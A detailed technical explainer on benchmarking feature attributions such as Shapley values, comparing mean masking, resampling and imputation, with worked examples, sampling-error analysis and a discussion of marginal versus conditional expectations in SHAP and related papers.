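To check whether masking is suitable for their model, evaluators can run it once with every feature at its mean and compare the output with the model's average prediction on the training data. In the example, the average prediction is 2.5, while the output at the mean is 4.5 or 0.5, depending on the threshold. A gap this large is a good reason to use resampling instead. A small gap is weaker evidence that masking is suitable, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when all features are hidden and reappear once the evaluator restores some of them.

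## Hiding features by resampling, and the assumption of independence

Resampling gives the hidden features values from real training rows instead of their means. For one test input and one set of kept features, the procedure in *Explainable AI for Trees* has four steps:

1. Draw a row at random from the training data.
2. Copy its values into the hidden features, leaving the kept features at their original values.
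3. Run the model on the combined input and record the output.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 100 outputs, and average them.

If $z^{(r)}$ is the $r$-th row drawn and $n$ is the number of draws, the result is

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{r=1}^{n} f\left(x_S,\, z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\right)$$

When we hide the cough of the earlier patient, who has a fever and a cough, the sickness score is 10 if the drawn row has a cough and 2 if it does not. If 53 of the 100 drawn rows have a cough, the estimate is (53 × 10 + 47 × 2)/100 = 6.24, compared with a marginal expectation of 6.

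### Why the model need not be linear

Each of the $N$ training rows has the same chance of selection, so the expected value of a single output is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f\left(x_S,\, z^{(r)}_{\bar S}\right)\right] = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(x_S,\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\right)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training row. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, with the training data as the distribution of the hidden features. An average of $n$ such outputs has the same expected value, so resampling gives the marginal expectation on average, and more draws bring it closer.

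This argument works for any function $f$. Resampling runs the model on each sample and averages the outputs, while masking averages the feature values and then runs the model once. That is why the threshold $t$ in $4\,[x_1 > t]$ affects masking but not resampling.

Because the averaging comes last, the scale of the output affects the result. A classifier may report a probability p or its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If two drawn rows give log-odds of −4 and 2, their average is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. But the probabilities for the two rows are 0.02 and 0.88, which average 0.45. An evaluator should therefore record the output on the scale that the attribution explains. *Explainable AI for Trees* notes that there is no simple way to convert Shapley values exactly from one scale to the other when the conversion is non-linear.

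### What independence adds

Independence is needed only to interpret the result as a conditional expectation. For features with a finite number of values, the conditional expectation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = \sum_{z} f(x_S, z)\, p(X_{\bar S} = z \mid X_S = x_S)$$

If the hidden features are independent of the kept ones, $p(X_{\bar S} = z \mid X_S = x_S)$ equals $p(X_{\bar S} = z)$, and the sum becomes the marginal expectation. In the sickness data the two symptoms are not independent, so resampling gives about 6, while the conditional expectation is 8.4.

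*Explainable AI for Trees* states the condition as independence of the input features. A single point on the curve requires a weaker condition, which allows dependence among the hidden features and among the kept features.

A whole curve requires a stronger independence assumption than a single point does. Suppose the evaluator restores every feature, one at a time. At the first step, feature 1 must be independent of all the others. At the second, features 1 and 2 together must be independent of the rest, so feature 2 must be independent of features 3, 4 and so on. By the last step, all the features must be independent of each other.

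Restoring more features at each step weakens the independence requirement. If the evaluator restores 33 features at a time, the features within each group of 33 may depend on each other, as long as the groups are independent. The features with negative scores, which keep positive never restores, form one more group. But each patient has a different ranking and therefore different groups, so few real datasets with correlated features would meet even this weaker condition.

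### Whole rows and separate columns

The evaluator copies all the hidden values from the same training row. This preserves the relationships among the hidden features and breaks only their relationship with the kept ones.

For example, consider the model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 x_3$$

where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal, and are both +1 or both −1 with equal chance. $x_1$ is independent of them. In every training row, the product $x_2 x_3$ is 1. If we keep $x_1$ and hide the other two, whole rows therefore give $x_1 + 1$.

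An evaluator could instead draw each column separately, taking $x_2$ from one training row and $x_3$ from another. Half the draws would then pair +1 with −1, a combination that never occurs in the data, and the product would average 0. Mean masking also gives 0, because both means are 0. The table shows the expected results for an input with $x_2 = x_3 = 1$.

| Hidden features | Whole rows | Separate columns | Mean masking | Conditional expectation |
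|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | $x_1 + 1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 + 1$ |
| $x_3$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 + 1$ |

Whole rows match the conditional expectation when the linked pair is hidden together, but not when the evaluator keeps one of the two.

Chen and colleagues call the distribution from separate columns the product of marginals. Resampling from separate columns corrects masking's error in the average of a squared term or a threshold that involves one feature, but not in the average of a product of two correlated features. When both symptoms are hidden, for instance, separate columns give an average sickness score of 3.5, the same as masking, while whole rows give the patients' true average of 4.4.

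Drawing whole rows also helps with one-hot coding. In the earlier example of patients from the north (40%), south (35%) and west (25%), each drawn row supplies exactly one region if the evaluator hides all three columns. Drawing each column separately would leave 29% of the altered inputs with no region and give another 26% two or three. But if the evaluator keeps only the north column of a northern patient, 60% of the drawn whole rows would add a second region.

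### Sampling error

The estimate depends on which rows the evaluator draws. If the outputs for different rows have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ outputs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In the model $4\,[x_1 > t] + 3x_2 - 2x_3$, hiding only $x_1$ makes the output vary by 4 points between rows, with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 draws, the standard error is 2/10 = 0.2. Halving it would take 400 draws.

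The error is usually largest at the left of the curve, where most features are hidden. In this example, the standard error is 0.27 with every feature hidden and 0.1 with only $x_3$ hidden. It is zero when every feature is kept, because the drawn rows then have no effect.

SHAP's older `keep_resample` function draws its rows with `sklearn.utils.resample`, from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn. By default, it draws with replacement, so the same row can appear twice. Repeats hardly matter when the training set has thousands of rows, but they would matter if the code drew from only a small part of the table, which is worth checking before reusing the code. Drawing 100 times from the same 100 rows would produce only about 63 different rows and raise the standard error in the example from 0.2 to 0.28.

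The newer `Independent` masker uses at most 100 background rows by default. SHAP's documentation describes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as reasonable choices. For outputs with a standard deviation of 2, the standard errors of the mean would be 2, 0.63, 0.2 and 0.06, respectively. A single random row is therefore a poor choice for estimating a marginal expectation, though a deliberately chosen row can serve as a reference input.

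The masker uses `shap.utils.sample` to reduce a larger dataset to 100 rows. According to SHAP's documentation, this function has sampled without replacement since version 0.42, and results may differ across that change even with the same seed. Sampling without replacement reduces the error noticeably only for small datasets. With 100 rows out of 200, the standard error falls from 0.2 to 0.14.

### The same rows for every test input

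`keep_resample` uses the same 100 rows for every test input, so an unusual set of rows shifts many of the outputs in the same direction. Averaging over test inputs therefore does not remove the error.

Suppose there are $m$ test inputs, and the outputs for each have standard deviation $\sigma$ across the drawn rows. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the outputs for two test inputs that use the same row, the standard error of the average over all test inputs is

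$$\text{SE} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right)}$$

With every feature hidden, the altered input is the drawn row, whichever patient the evaluator started with. The errors for different test inputs therefore have a correlation of 1, and the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ however many test inputs there are. For $\sigma = 2$ and 100 draws, that is 0.2. If each of 100 test inputs had its own random rows, the errors would be independent and the standard error would be 0.02. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.14, so even partly shared errors remove most of the benefit of averaging.

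Averaging over the study's ten models reduces the error more. Each model has its own split of the data, so the drawn rows generally differ between models. If the draws were fully independent, an error of 0.2 would fall to about 0.06.

Sharing rows helps when the evaluator compares two attributions, because much of the error is the same for both and cancels in the difference. For example, the earlier comparison in the three-feature model, between the Shapley values and the faulty attribution that ranks $x_2$ first, might use 100 test inputs that all equal (1, 1, 1). Both curves start with everything hidden and end with $x_1$ and $x_2$ kept. If both use the same rows, their errors differ only at the point where a single feature is kept.

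| Rows used | Standard error of the difference in area | Chance that the faulty attribution wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same 100 rows for both attributions and all inputs | 0.083 | 2% |
| Separate 100 rows for each attribution, shared by all inputs | 0.19 | 19% |
| Same rows for both attributions, new rows for each input | 0.008 | Practically zero |

The last design needs no more model outputs than the other two. It would be a better default than the one in the older code, which takes a single seed from the caller. With the older function, the caller must pass the same seed for each explanation method to get the benefit of shared rows.

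With shared rows, an evaluator can also estimate the error of a comparison without running the model again. The area is an average over drawn rows, so the evaluator can compute each method's area for every row separately and take the difference. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by 10, which in the example is 0.83 / 10 = 0.083. The older function averages the outputs before it returns a result, so the evaluator would have to change it to save the separate outputs.

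### Rows shared with the attribution method

Attribution methods may need background rows too. Independent Tree SHAP, the version of TreeExplainer that assumes the kept and hidden features are independent, compares the input with each background row and averages the resulting Shapley values. The experiments in *Explainable AI for Trees* used 200 rows.

If the attribution and the test use the same rows, the test cannot detect errors that come from those rows. In the three-feature example, about 2% of random sets of 100 rows have so many rows with $x_1 = 1$, or so few with $x_2 = 1$, that the estimated Shapley value of $x_2$ is larger than that of $x_1$. The wrong ranking would then get the larger area in a test on those rows, but usually the smaller area in a test on new rows.

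This can happen by accident in the newer code. `shap.utils.sample` has a default seed of 0, so two `Independent` maskers built from the same large training table contain the same 100 rows unless the user changes the settings. An evaluator who uses one masker for the attribution and the other for the test should draw two separate background sets beforehand.

### Cost

For a single model and explanation method, keep positive needs 110,000 model outputs with resampling (10,000 for each of the eleven fractions) and 1,100 with masking. The number of features does not affect either figure, though a model with more features may take longer to run.

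A full benchmark needs many more model outputs. SHAP's older list of experiments includes ten explanation methods for tree classifiers and six metrics that use resampling. With the study's settings, running all of them on one trained model takes 6.6 million outputs, and ten training splits take 66 million. At a millisecond per output, the 66 million would take about 18 hours, while the same six metrics with masking would take 11 minutes. In practice, the code passes the altered inputs to the model in large tables, which is usually much faster than running them one at a time.

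Some of the outputs are redundant. When all test inputs share the same rows, the point with every feature hidden needs only 100 outputs instead of 10,000. The flat part of a keep-positive curve needs no new outputs either, because the set of kept features no longer changes. If half of the features have positive scores for each patient and the fractions rise in steps of 10%, only five points need the full 10,000 outputs. The total falls from 110,000 to 50,100, and the area stays the same.

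## How keep absolute measures accuracy instead of output

Keep absolute ranks features by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. This ranking can mix features that raise the output with features that lower it, so the output could rise or fall as the evaluator restores them. *Explainable AI for Trees* therefore measures the model's accuracy instead, which should rise early if the attribution is good.

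The three-feature model from earlier, $4\,[x_1 > t] + 3x_2 - 2x_3$, shows why the output is an unsuitable measure for keep absolute. The Shapley values are ±2 for $x_1$, ±1.5 for $x_2$ and ±1 for $x_3$, each positive for half of the inputs and negative for the other half. With resampling, the output averaged over all inputs therefore stays at 2.5 along the whole curve, whichever feature is kept first.

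The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution for every test input, and sort each input's features by absolute score, largest first.
2. Choose a fraction of the features. Keep that many from the top of each list and hide the rest.
3. Run the model on all the altered inputs and measure how accurately the outputs predict the true labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for eleven fractions, plot accuracy against the fraction, and compute the area under the curve.

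Unlike keep positive, keep absolute needs labels. For the kidney data, the label is whether the patient progressed to end-stage renal disease within four years.

Keep absolute also puts no cap on the number of kept features, because an absolute score is never negative. The metric eventually restores every feature, so the curve ends at the model's ordinary accuracy for every attribution. The area under the curve depends only on how accuracy changes before that point.

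Keep absolute cannot detect a wrong sign. Giving $x_2$ a score of −1.5 instead of 1.5 lowered the keep-positive area by 0.75 in the earlier example, but it does not change the keep-absolute result. Because it ignores signs, keep absolute is a fairer test than keep positive for methods such as gain, which never produce negative scores.

### AUROC and R² as the height of the curve

The older experiment list in SHAP uses AUROC for the kidney data, where the model classifies patients, and R² for two synthetic regression datasets.

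AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher output than a random patient without it, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two patients with the condition have outputs of 0.9 and 0.4, and three patients without it have outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient with the condition has the higher output in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. This chance equals the area under a curve, which gives AUROC its name. The curve plots the share of patients with the condition whose outputs are above a threshold against the same share for patients without it, as the threshold varies.

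R² compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the mean label for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of test input $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction and $\bar y$ is the mean label. A perfect model has an R² of 1. Predicting the mean for every input gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative R², which has no lower limit.

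With no features kept, masking turns every test input into the same input, so the model gives the same output $c$ for all of them. Resampling also gives a single output if all test inputs share the same training rows. Every pair is then a tie, and the AUROC curve starts at exactly 0.5. The R² curve starts at

$$R^2 = -\frac{(c - \bar y)^2}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

for $m$ test inputs. This is 0 if $c$ equals the mean label and negative otherwise. If the labels equal the three-feature model's own outputs, their mean is 2.5 and their variance is 7.25. Resampling gives $c = 2.5$, apart from sampling error, so the curve starts at 0. Masking gives 4.5 or 0.5, depending on the threshold, so it starts at −0.55.

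Under resampling, restoring the features in the order given by the Shapley values produces R² values of 0, 0.55, 0.86 and 1, with an area under the curve of 0.64. Restoring $x_2$ before $x_1$ produces 0, 0.31, 0.86 and 1, with an area of 0.56.

A local attribution can rank features differently for each patient, so it can do much better than a global one. Suppose the label and the output both equal $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features. Their Shapley values are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so keep absolute first restores whichever feature has the larger absolute value for that patient, and the R² with one feature kept is 0.82. A global method restores the same feature for everyone and gets an R² of 0.5. A hospital that took only one measurement per patient could not expect to reach 0.82, because choosing the larger feature requires knowing both.

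AUROC is noisy with only 100 test inputs. If 20 of the 100 patients progressed and the outputs were random numbers, the standard error would be 0.07. Averaging over ten independent test sets would reduce it to about 0.02. A comparison between two attributions is usually more precise, because both are tested on the same patients and some of the error cancels.

### Scoring the average output or averaging the loss

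Resampling produces many outputs for each test input, and the evaluator can average them before or after measuring the error. The two implementations in SHAP differ in which order they use.

In SHAP's older code, `keep_resample` averages the 100 outputs for each test input and then computes the accuracy from these averages. SHAP's newer notebook replaces the model with a loss function, which measures the error of a single prediction. For regression, the loss is the squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$. For classification, it is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class.

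The loss function takes both the features and the label, so the notebook combines two maskers. `Independent` hides features, while `Fixed`, as e0hyl explains, leaves its input unchanged, which preserves the true label. `Independent` then averages the loss, rather than the model's output, over the background rows. A lower curve is better when it measures loss, which is why SHAP describes its scores as areas under "(or over)" the curves.

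For squared error, the difference between the two procedures is exact. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the outputs for one test input and $\bar a$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} (y - a_r)^2 = (y - \bar a)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} (a_r - \bar a)^2$$

With squared loss, the average loss equals the loss of the average output plus the variance of the outputs over the draws. For example, hiding $x_1$ for the input (1, 1, 1) in the three-feature model gives outputs of 5 and 1 equally often. If the label is 5, these outputs have losses of 0 and 16, which average 8. The average output is 3, which has a loss of 4. The difference between 8 and 4 is the variance of the outputs.

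Masking produces only one output per input, so the order makes no difference. With resampling, the order can change which attribution scores better. Suppose the true label is $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the model is $f = x_1 + 1.5x_2$, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the expected losses with many draws.

| Features kept | Loss of the average output | Average loss |
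|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5.25 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3.25 |
| $x_2$ | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values are $x_1$ and $1.5x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first. If the evaluator averages the outputs over draws and then computes the loss, restoring $x_2$ first scores worse than restoring $x_1$ first, with a larger area under the loss curve (1.19 against 1.06). If the evaluator computes the loss for each draw and then averages the losses, restoring $x_2$ first scores better (2.5 against 3). The model's output depends more on $x_2$, so restoring $x_2$ removes more of the variance over draws, and only the average loss includes that variance.

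For log loss, the average loss is also at least as large as the loss of the average probability. If the true class gets a probability of 0.9 in one draw and 0.1 in another, the average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69, but the two losses average 1.20. A few draws in which the model gives the true class a very low probability can therefore account for most of the average loss.

AUROC cannot replace the loss function in the newer code, because it compares pairs of patients and cannot be computed for a single one. Under masking, log-odds and probabilities give the same AUROC because they rank the patients identically. Under resampling, the AUROC may differ between the two scales, because the outputs are averaged over draws before the patients are ranked. In the earlier example, two draws gave average log-odds of −1 but an average probability of 0.45. A patient with those draws would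 rank below a patient with log-odds of −0.8 (a probability of 0.31) in both draws on the log-odds scale, but above that patient on the probability scale.

### When the model itself is wrong

Accuracy depends on the labels as well as the model, so keep absolute can penalise an attribution for describing the model correctly. Suppose the label depends only on $x_1$, but the model also uses $x_2$:

$$y = x_1, \qquad f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$$

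Again, each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The Shapley values are $x_1$ and $2x_2$. For every patient, $x_2$ has twice as large an effect on the output as $x_1$, so a faithful attribution must rank it first.

| Features kept | Average output | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $2x_2$ | 5 | −4 |
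| Both | $x_1 + 2x_2$ | 4 | −3 |

The correct Shapley values rank $x_2$ first, which gives an R² curve of 0, −4, −3 with an area of −2.75. Ranking $x_1$ first gives a curve of 0, 1, −3 with an area of −0.25. An attribution that gives $x_2$ a score of zero, as if the model did not use it, therefore scores higher than the correct Shapley values. Random scores also do better than the Shapley values, with an average area of −1.5.

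Changing the measure of accuracy does not solve the problem. If the task is to predict whether $x_1$ is positive, the AUROC areas are 0.56 with $x_2$ first and 0.81 with $x_1$ first. If we average the squared errors, as in the newer code, the areas under the loss curve are 5.5 with $x_2$ first and 4.5 with $x_1$ first, so putting $x_1$ first still scores better. Keep positive does not have this problem because it ignores the labels. For the input (1, 1), it gives an area of 1.75 with $x_2$ first and 1.25 with $x_1$ first.

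The example is extreme, since the model predicts worse than the mean label does. For an accurate model, the two aims mostly agree. Suppose that the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, that feature $i$ has a true coefficient of $\beta_i$, and that the model uses $w_i$ instead. Hiding the feature adds $\beta_i^2$ to the mean squared error of the average output, and keeping it adds $(\beta_i - w_i)^2$. Restoring it therefore reduces the error by

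$$\beta_i^2 - (\beta_i - w_i)^2 = w_i\,(2\beta_i - w_i)$$

If the model is correct, this equals $w_i^2$, so the features with the largest effect on the output also improve accuracy the most. A coefficient that is 10% too large or too small reduces the improvement by only 1%. But restoring a feature makes the predictions worse if $w_i$ has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true coefficient. An overfitted model can have many such features, especially if it has hundreds of inputs and few training patients.

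The evaluator can see this problem in the curve. In the example, R² rises to 1 with only $x_1$ kept and then falls to −3. If the model is much more accurate with some features hidden than with none hidden, it is probably using features that make its predictions worse, and the evaluator should not read the area as a measure of faithfulness.

Replacing the true labels with the model's own outputs for the full inputs avoids the conflict. The R² curve in the example becomes 0, 0.8, 1 when $x_2$ comes first and 0, 0.2, 1 when $x_1$ does, so the faithful order now scores higher, with an area of 0.65 against 0.35. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make the same distinction in *Explaining by Removing*, where they separate explanation methods that measure loss against the label from those that measure it against the model's output.

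However, many users care about accuracy. A doctor may want to know which measurements helped the model predict disease correctly, and $x_2$ should rank low for that purpose. The true labels are then the right choice, but the result describes how useful the features are as well as how the model behaves.

### Shapley values of the loss

An attribution can also explain accuracy directly. For this, the value function is minus the average loss, so that a larger value is better:

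$$v_{\text{loss}}(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(y,\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function. The Shapley formula stays the same. A positive score now means that the feature reduced the loss for this patient, and a negative score means that it increased it. Covert and colleagues list this approach as LossSHAP, next to SHAP, which explains the prediction.

*Explainable AI for Trees* recommends explaining a model's loss to debug and monitor it, and uses such explanations to find features that were degrading a hospital model's performance over time. Independent Tree SHAP computes these explanations with an approximation that Lundberg and Lee had developed for neural networks. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees, the number of background rows and the number of leaves per tree.

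In the wrong-model example, the patients whose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal have an average squared error of 6 with neither feature known, 4 with $x_1$ known, 2 with $x_2$ known and 4 with both known. Knowing $x_1$ reduces the loss by 2 if it comes first and increases it by 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 2, because knowing it reduces the loss by 4 if it comes first and doesn't change the loss if it comes second. For the other half of the patients, whose features have opposite signs, the loss with only $x_2$ known is 10, and the Shapley values are 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$.

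Over all patients, the average score is therefore 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Ranking each patient's features by the absolute size of that patient's scores gives an average-loss curve of 6, 3, 4, with an area of 4. This is better than putting $x_1$ first for everyone (4.5) or ranking by the Shapley values of the output (5.5). The better result does not show that the loss values describe the output better, because their average for $x_2$ is 0 even though $x_2$ has the larger effect on the output for every patient.

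Loss values match the metric best when features are ranked by signed value, but keep absolute discards the signs. The problem is clearest when the loss is computed from the average output, as in the older code. In the example, $x_1$ then has loss values of −1 for patients with equal features and 3 for the others, while $x_2$ has −2 and −6. Ranking by absolute size puts $x_2$ first for every patient and gives the worst possible R² curve, 0, −4, −3. Ranking by signed value, from the largest reduction in loss down, puts $x_1$ first and gives 0, 1, −3. With `SequentialMasker`, the user can combine such a signed ranking with a loss function.

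Unlike Shapley values of the output, Shapley values of the loss require the true label, so a doctor cannot compute them for a new patient whose outcome is unknown.

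## Correlated features, imputation and retraining

If two features are closely related, keeping one and resampling the other can produce inputs that never occur. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal chance, and that the model is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10\,[x_1 \neq x_2]$$

The second term is 0 for every real input, so real outputs are 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), we keep $x_1$ and resample $x_2$. Half of the drawn rows have $x_2 = 1$ and give an output of 1, and the other half have $x_2 = 0$ and give 11. The average output is 6, although no real output exceeds 1.

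| Features kept | Resampling | Mean masking | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 5.5 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The impossible inputs can affect which attribution scores higher. Under resampling, an attribution with a positive score for $x_1$ and a negative score for $x_2$ has a keep-positive curve of 0.5, 6, 6 and an area of 4.63. If both scores are positive and $x_1$ ranks first, the curve is 0.5, 6, 1 and the area is 3.38. With the conditional expectation instead of resampling, both attributions have an area of 0.88.

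The training data contain no information about the 10 in this model, because replacing it with −10 leaves the output on every real input unchanged. But it lowers the resampled value with $x_1$ kept from 6 to −4. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make this point for any data whose features obey exact constraints. Many functions then give identical outputs on all real inputs and so have the same conditional Shapley values, but their marginal Shapley values can differ.

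Images have the same problem. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If hiding pixels means blackening them, the explanation for a picture of a dog partly describes how the classifier reacts to black pixels.

Frye and colleagues measured how often such inputs spoil an explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden 0/1 number. In 1% of the points, which served as outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly. The right explanation for an outlier gives the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. With marginal expectations, about a quarter of the explanations failed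 this test at very low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional expectations produced far fewer errors.

The errors came from the mixed inputs. Combining some of a point's features with features from a row that has the opposite hidden number creates a new outlier, which the detector flags. Outlier detection is an especially hard case because the model's task is to react to unusual combinations. A model that adds up the effects of its features would be much less sensitive to such combinations.

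An evaluator can look for the problem by saving the individual outputs before averaging them. In the two-feature example, half of the outputs are 11, far outside the range of real outputs. Outputs within the normal range are weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because a model can give an ordinary-looking but meaningless output for an impossible input.

### Imputation with a normal distribution

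To predict the hidden features from the kept ones, *Explainable AI for Trees* uses the correlations in the data and assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. If $\mu$ contains the feature means and $\Sigma$ the covariances, the imputed values are

$$\hat x_{\bar S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\, (x_S - \mu_S)$$

The last factor is how far the patient's kept features are from their means. The two matrices before it convert this deviation into the expected deviation of the hidden features. If the kept and hidden features are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ is zero and imputation is the same as mean masking.

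In the two-feature example, both variances and the covariance are 0.25. Keeping $x_1 = 1$ therefore gives $\hat x_2 = 0.5 + (0.25/0.25)(1 - 0.5) = 1$. The altered input (1, 1) is a real input, and its output of 1 equals the conditional expectation.

Lundberg and colleagues give the example of hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, which is low in patients with anemia. Masking or resampling can pair a normal hematocrit with a record of anemia. Imputation is meant to prevent such pairings.

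Imputation accounts for correlation, but it gives the model a single predicted value instead of averaging the model's output over the possible values, which brings back the linearity assumption. In the earlier sickness data, keeping a fever gives an imputed cough of 0.5 + (0.15/0.25) × 0.5 = 0.8, the share of feverish patients who cough. A model that includes the product of fever and cough then gives a score of 2 + 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.4, which is the conditional expectation. But a decision tree with a threshold at 0.5 treats 0.8 as a cough and returns 10 instead of 8.4.

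Imputing a single value ignores the spread around it, which matters for a squared term such as the earlier blood-pressure term, $((b - 120)/20)^2$. Suppose that blood pressure and weight are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. For a patient whose weight is two standard deviations above the mean, the imputed blood pressure is 120 + 0.6 × 20 × 2 = 144, which adds 1.44 points of risk. But blood pressure among patients of this weight has a standard deviation of 16, which adds another $(16/20)^2 = 0.64$ points, so the conditional expectation is 2.08. Masking gives 0 and resampling gives 1, so imputation comes closest but is still too low.

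With no features kept, imputation has nothing to predict from and returns the feature means. The curve therefore starts at the same point as it does under mean masking, and has the same error there if the model is non-linear.

Imputed values can also be impossible. Suppose that 20% of patients have anemia and that its correlation with hematocrit is −0.6. A patient whose hematocrit is two standard deviations above the mean gets an imputed anemia value of 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.28, which is consistent with the correlation but impossible for a 0/1 feature. The formula also fails if the kept features include exact duplicates or all the columns of a one-hot category, because their covariance matrix has no inverse. The code has to drop a column or use a substitute for the inverse.

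The experiment list from SHAP gives no reason why its imputation metrics are commented out.

### True to the model or true to the data

Another drawback of imputation, as *Explainable AI for Trees* points out, is that it rewards explanation methods for giving credit to correlated features. Suppose three test results, $a$, $b$ and $c$, are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a fourth column contains their total, $t = a + b + c$. The model computes $a + b + c$ and ignores $t$. We explain the model's output of 3 for a patient with $a = b = c = 1$ and $t = 3$.

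| Scores for $a$, $b$, $c$, $t$ | Resampling curve | Area | Imputation curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (marginal Shapley values) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.88 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 1.88 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 (conditional Shapley values) | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.13 | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.63 |

Knowing $t$ is enough to predict the output exactly, so an attribution that ranks $t$ first scores well under imputation. Under resampling, restoring $t$ doesn't change the output, because the model doesn't use it. Shapley values score better on the test that treats hidden features the same way they do.

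This is part of a wider dispute about Shapley values. Papers on this dispute often call the marginal expectation "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional expectation "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real data lie.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for the marginal expectation. It distinguishes a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. A person's age may affect their blood pressure, but only the entered numbers affect the model's output. To find the effect of one entered number, we can set it to a fixed value and leave the others alone. The others then keep their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal expectation. On this view, the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee had presented as an approximation to the conditional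 one, is itself the right quantity.

In their simplest example, as in the earlier model that ignores the cough, the conditional expectation, unlike the marginal expectation, gives credit to a feature the model does not use.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, with simulated normal data and with smartphone measurements of human activity. They took $\alpha_j (x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution, where $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$, and found larger errors with conditional expectations than with marginal ones. This attribution is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiments measure how far apart the two kinds of values are, but which kind is right depends on the argument about causes.

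Frye and colleagues favour the conditional expectation because the marginal approach queries the model on mixed inputs it was not trained on, where neural networks in particular may behave erratically. The marginal approach can also hide bias. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned model made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both models.

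If the entry for sex no longer affects the new model's output, an attribution of zero correctly describes how the model works. An auditor would still be wrong to conclude that its predictions had become fairer, because the network can recover much the same information from other features.

Marginal Shapley values are harder to defend when a model has been deliberately built to manipulate them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work in which researchers built models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real inputs but behaved differently outside the data. The marginal Shapley values then gave the sensitive feature no credit, so the explanation missed what the model did with every real input. A keep-positive test with resampling runs the model on the same kind of mixed inputs, so it could also miss the model's reliance on the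 sensitive feature.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each approach suits a different purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it among the features to explain, its conditional Shapley values were nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. This is a fault if the goal is to describe the model, but it can help someone check whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive feature that its developers left out.

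One experiment on explaining a model used loan data and a logistic regression that predicts default. It replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the feature means, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal values than with the conditional ones. This test is remove positive with mean masking, and the log-odds are a linear function of the features. Each replacement therefore lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value, so no other order could lower them faster than the marginal one. The result confirms that marginal values suit this purpose, but it is not independent evidence.

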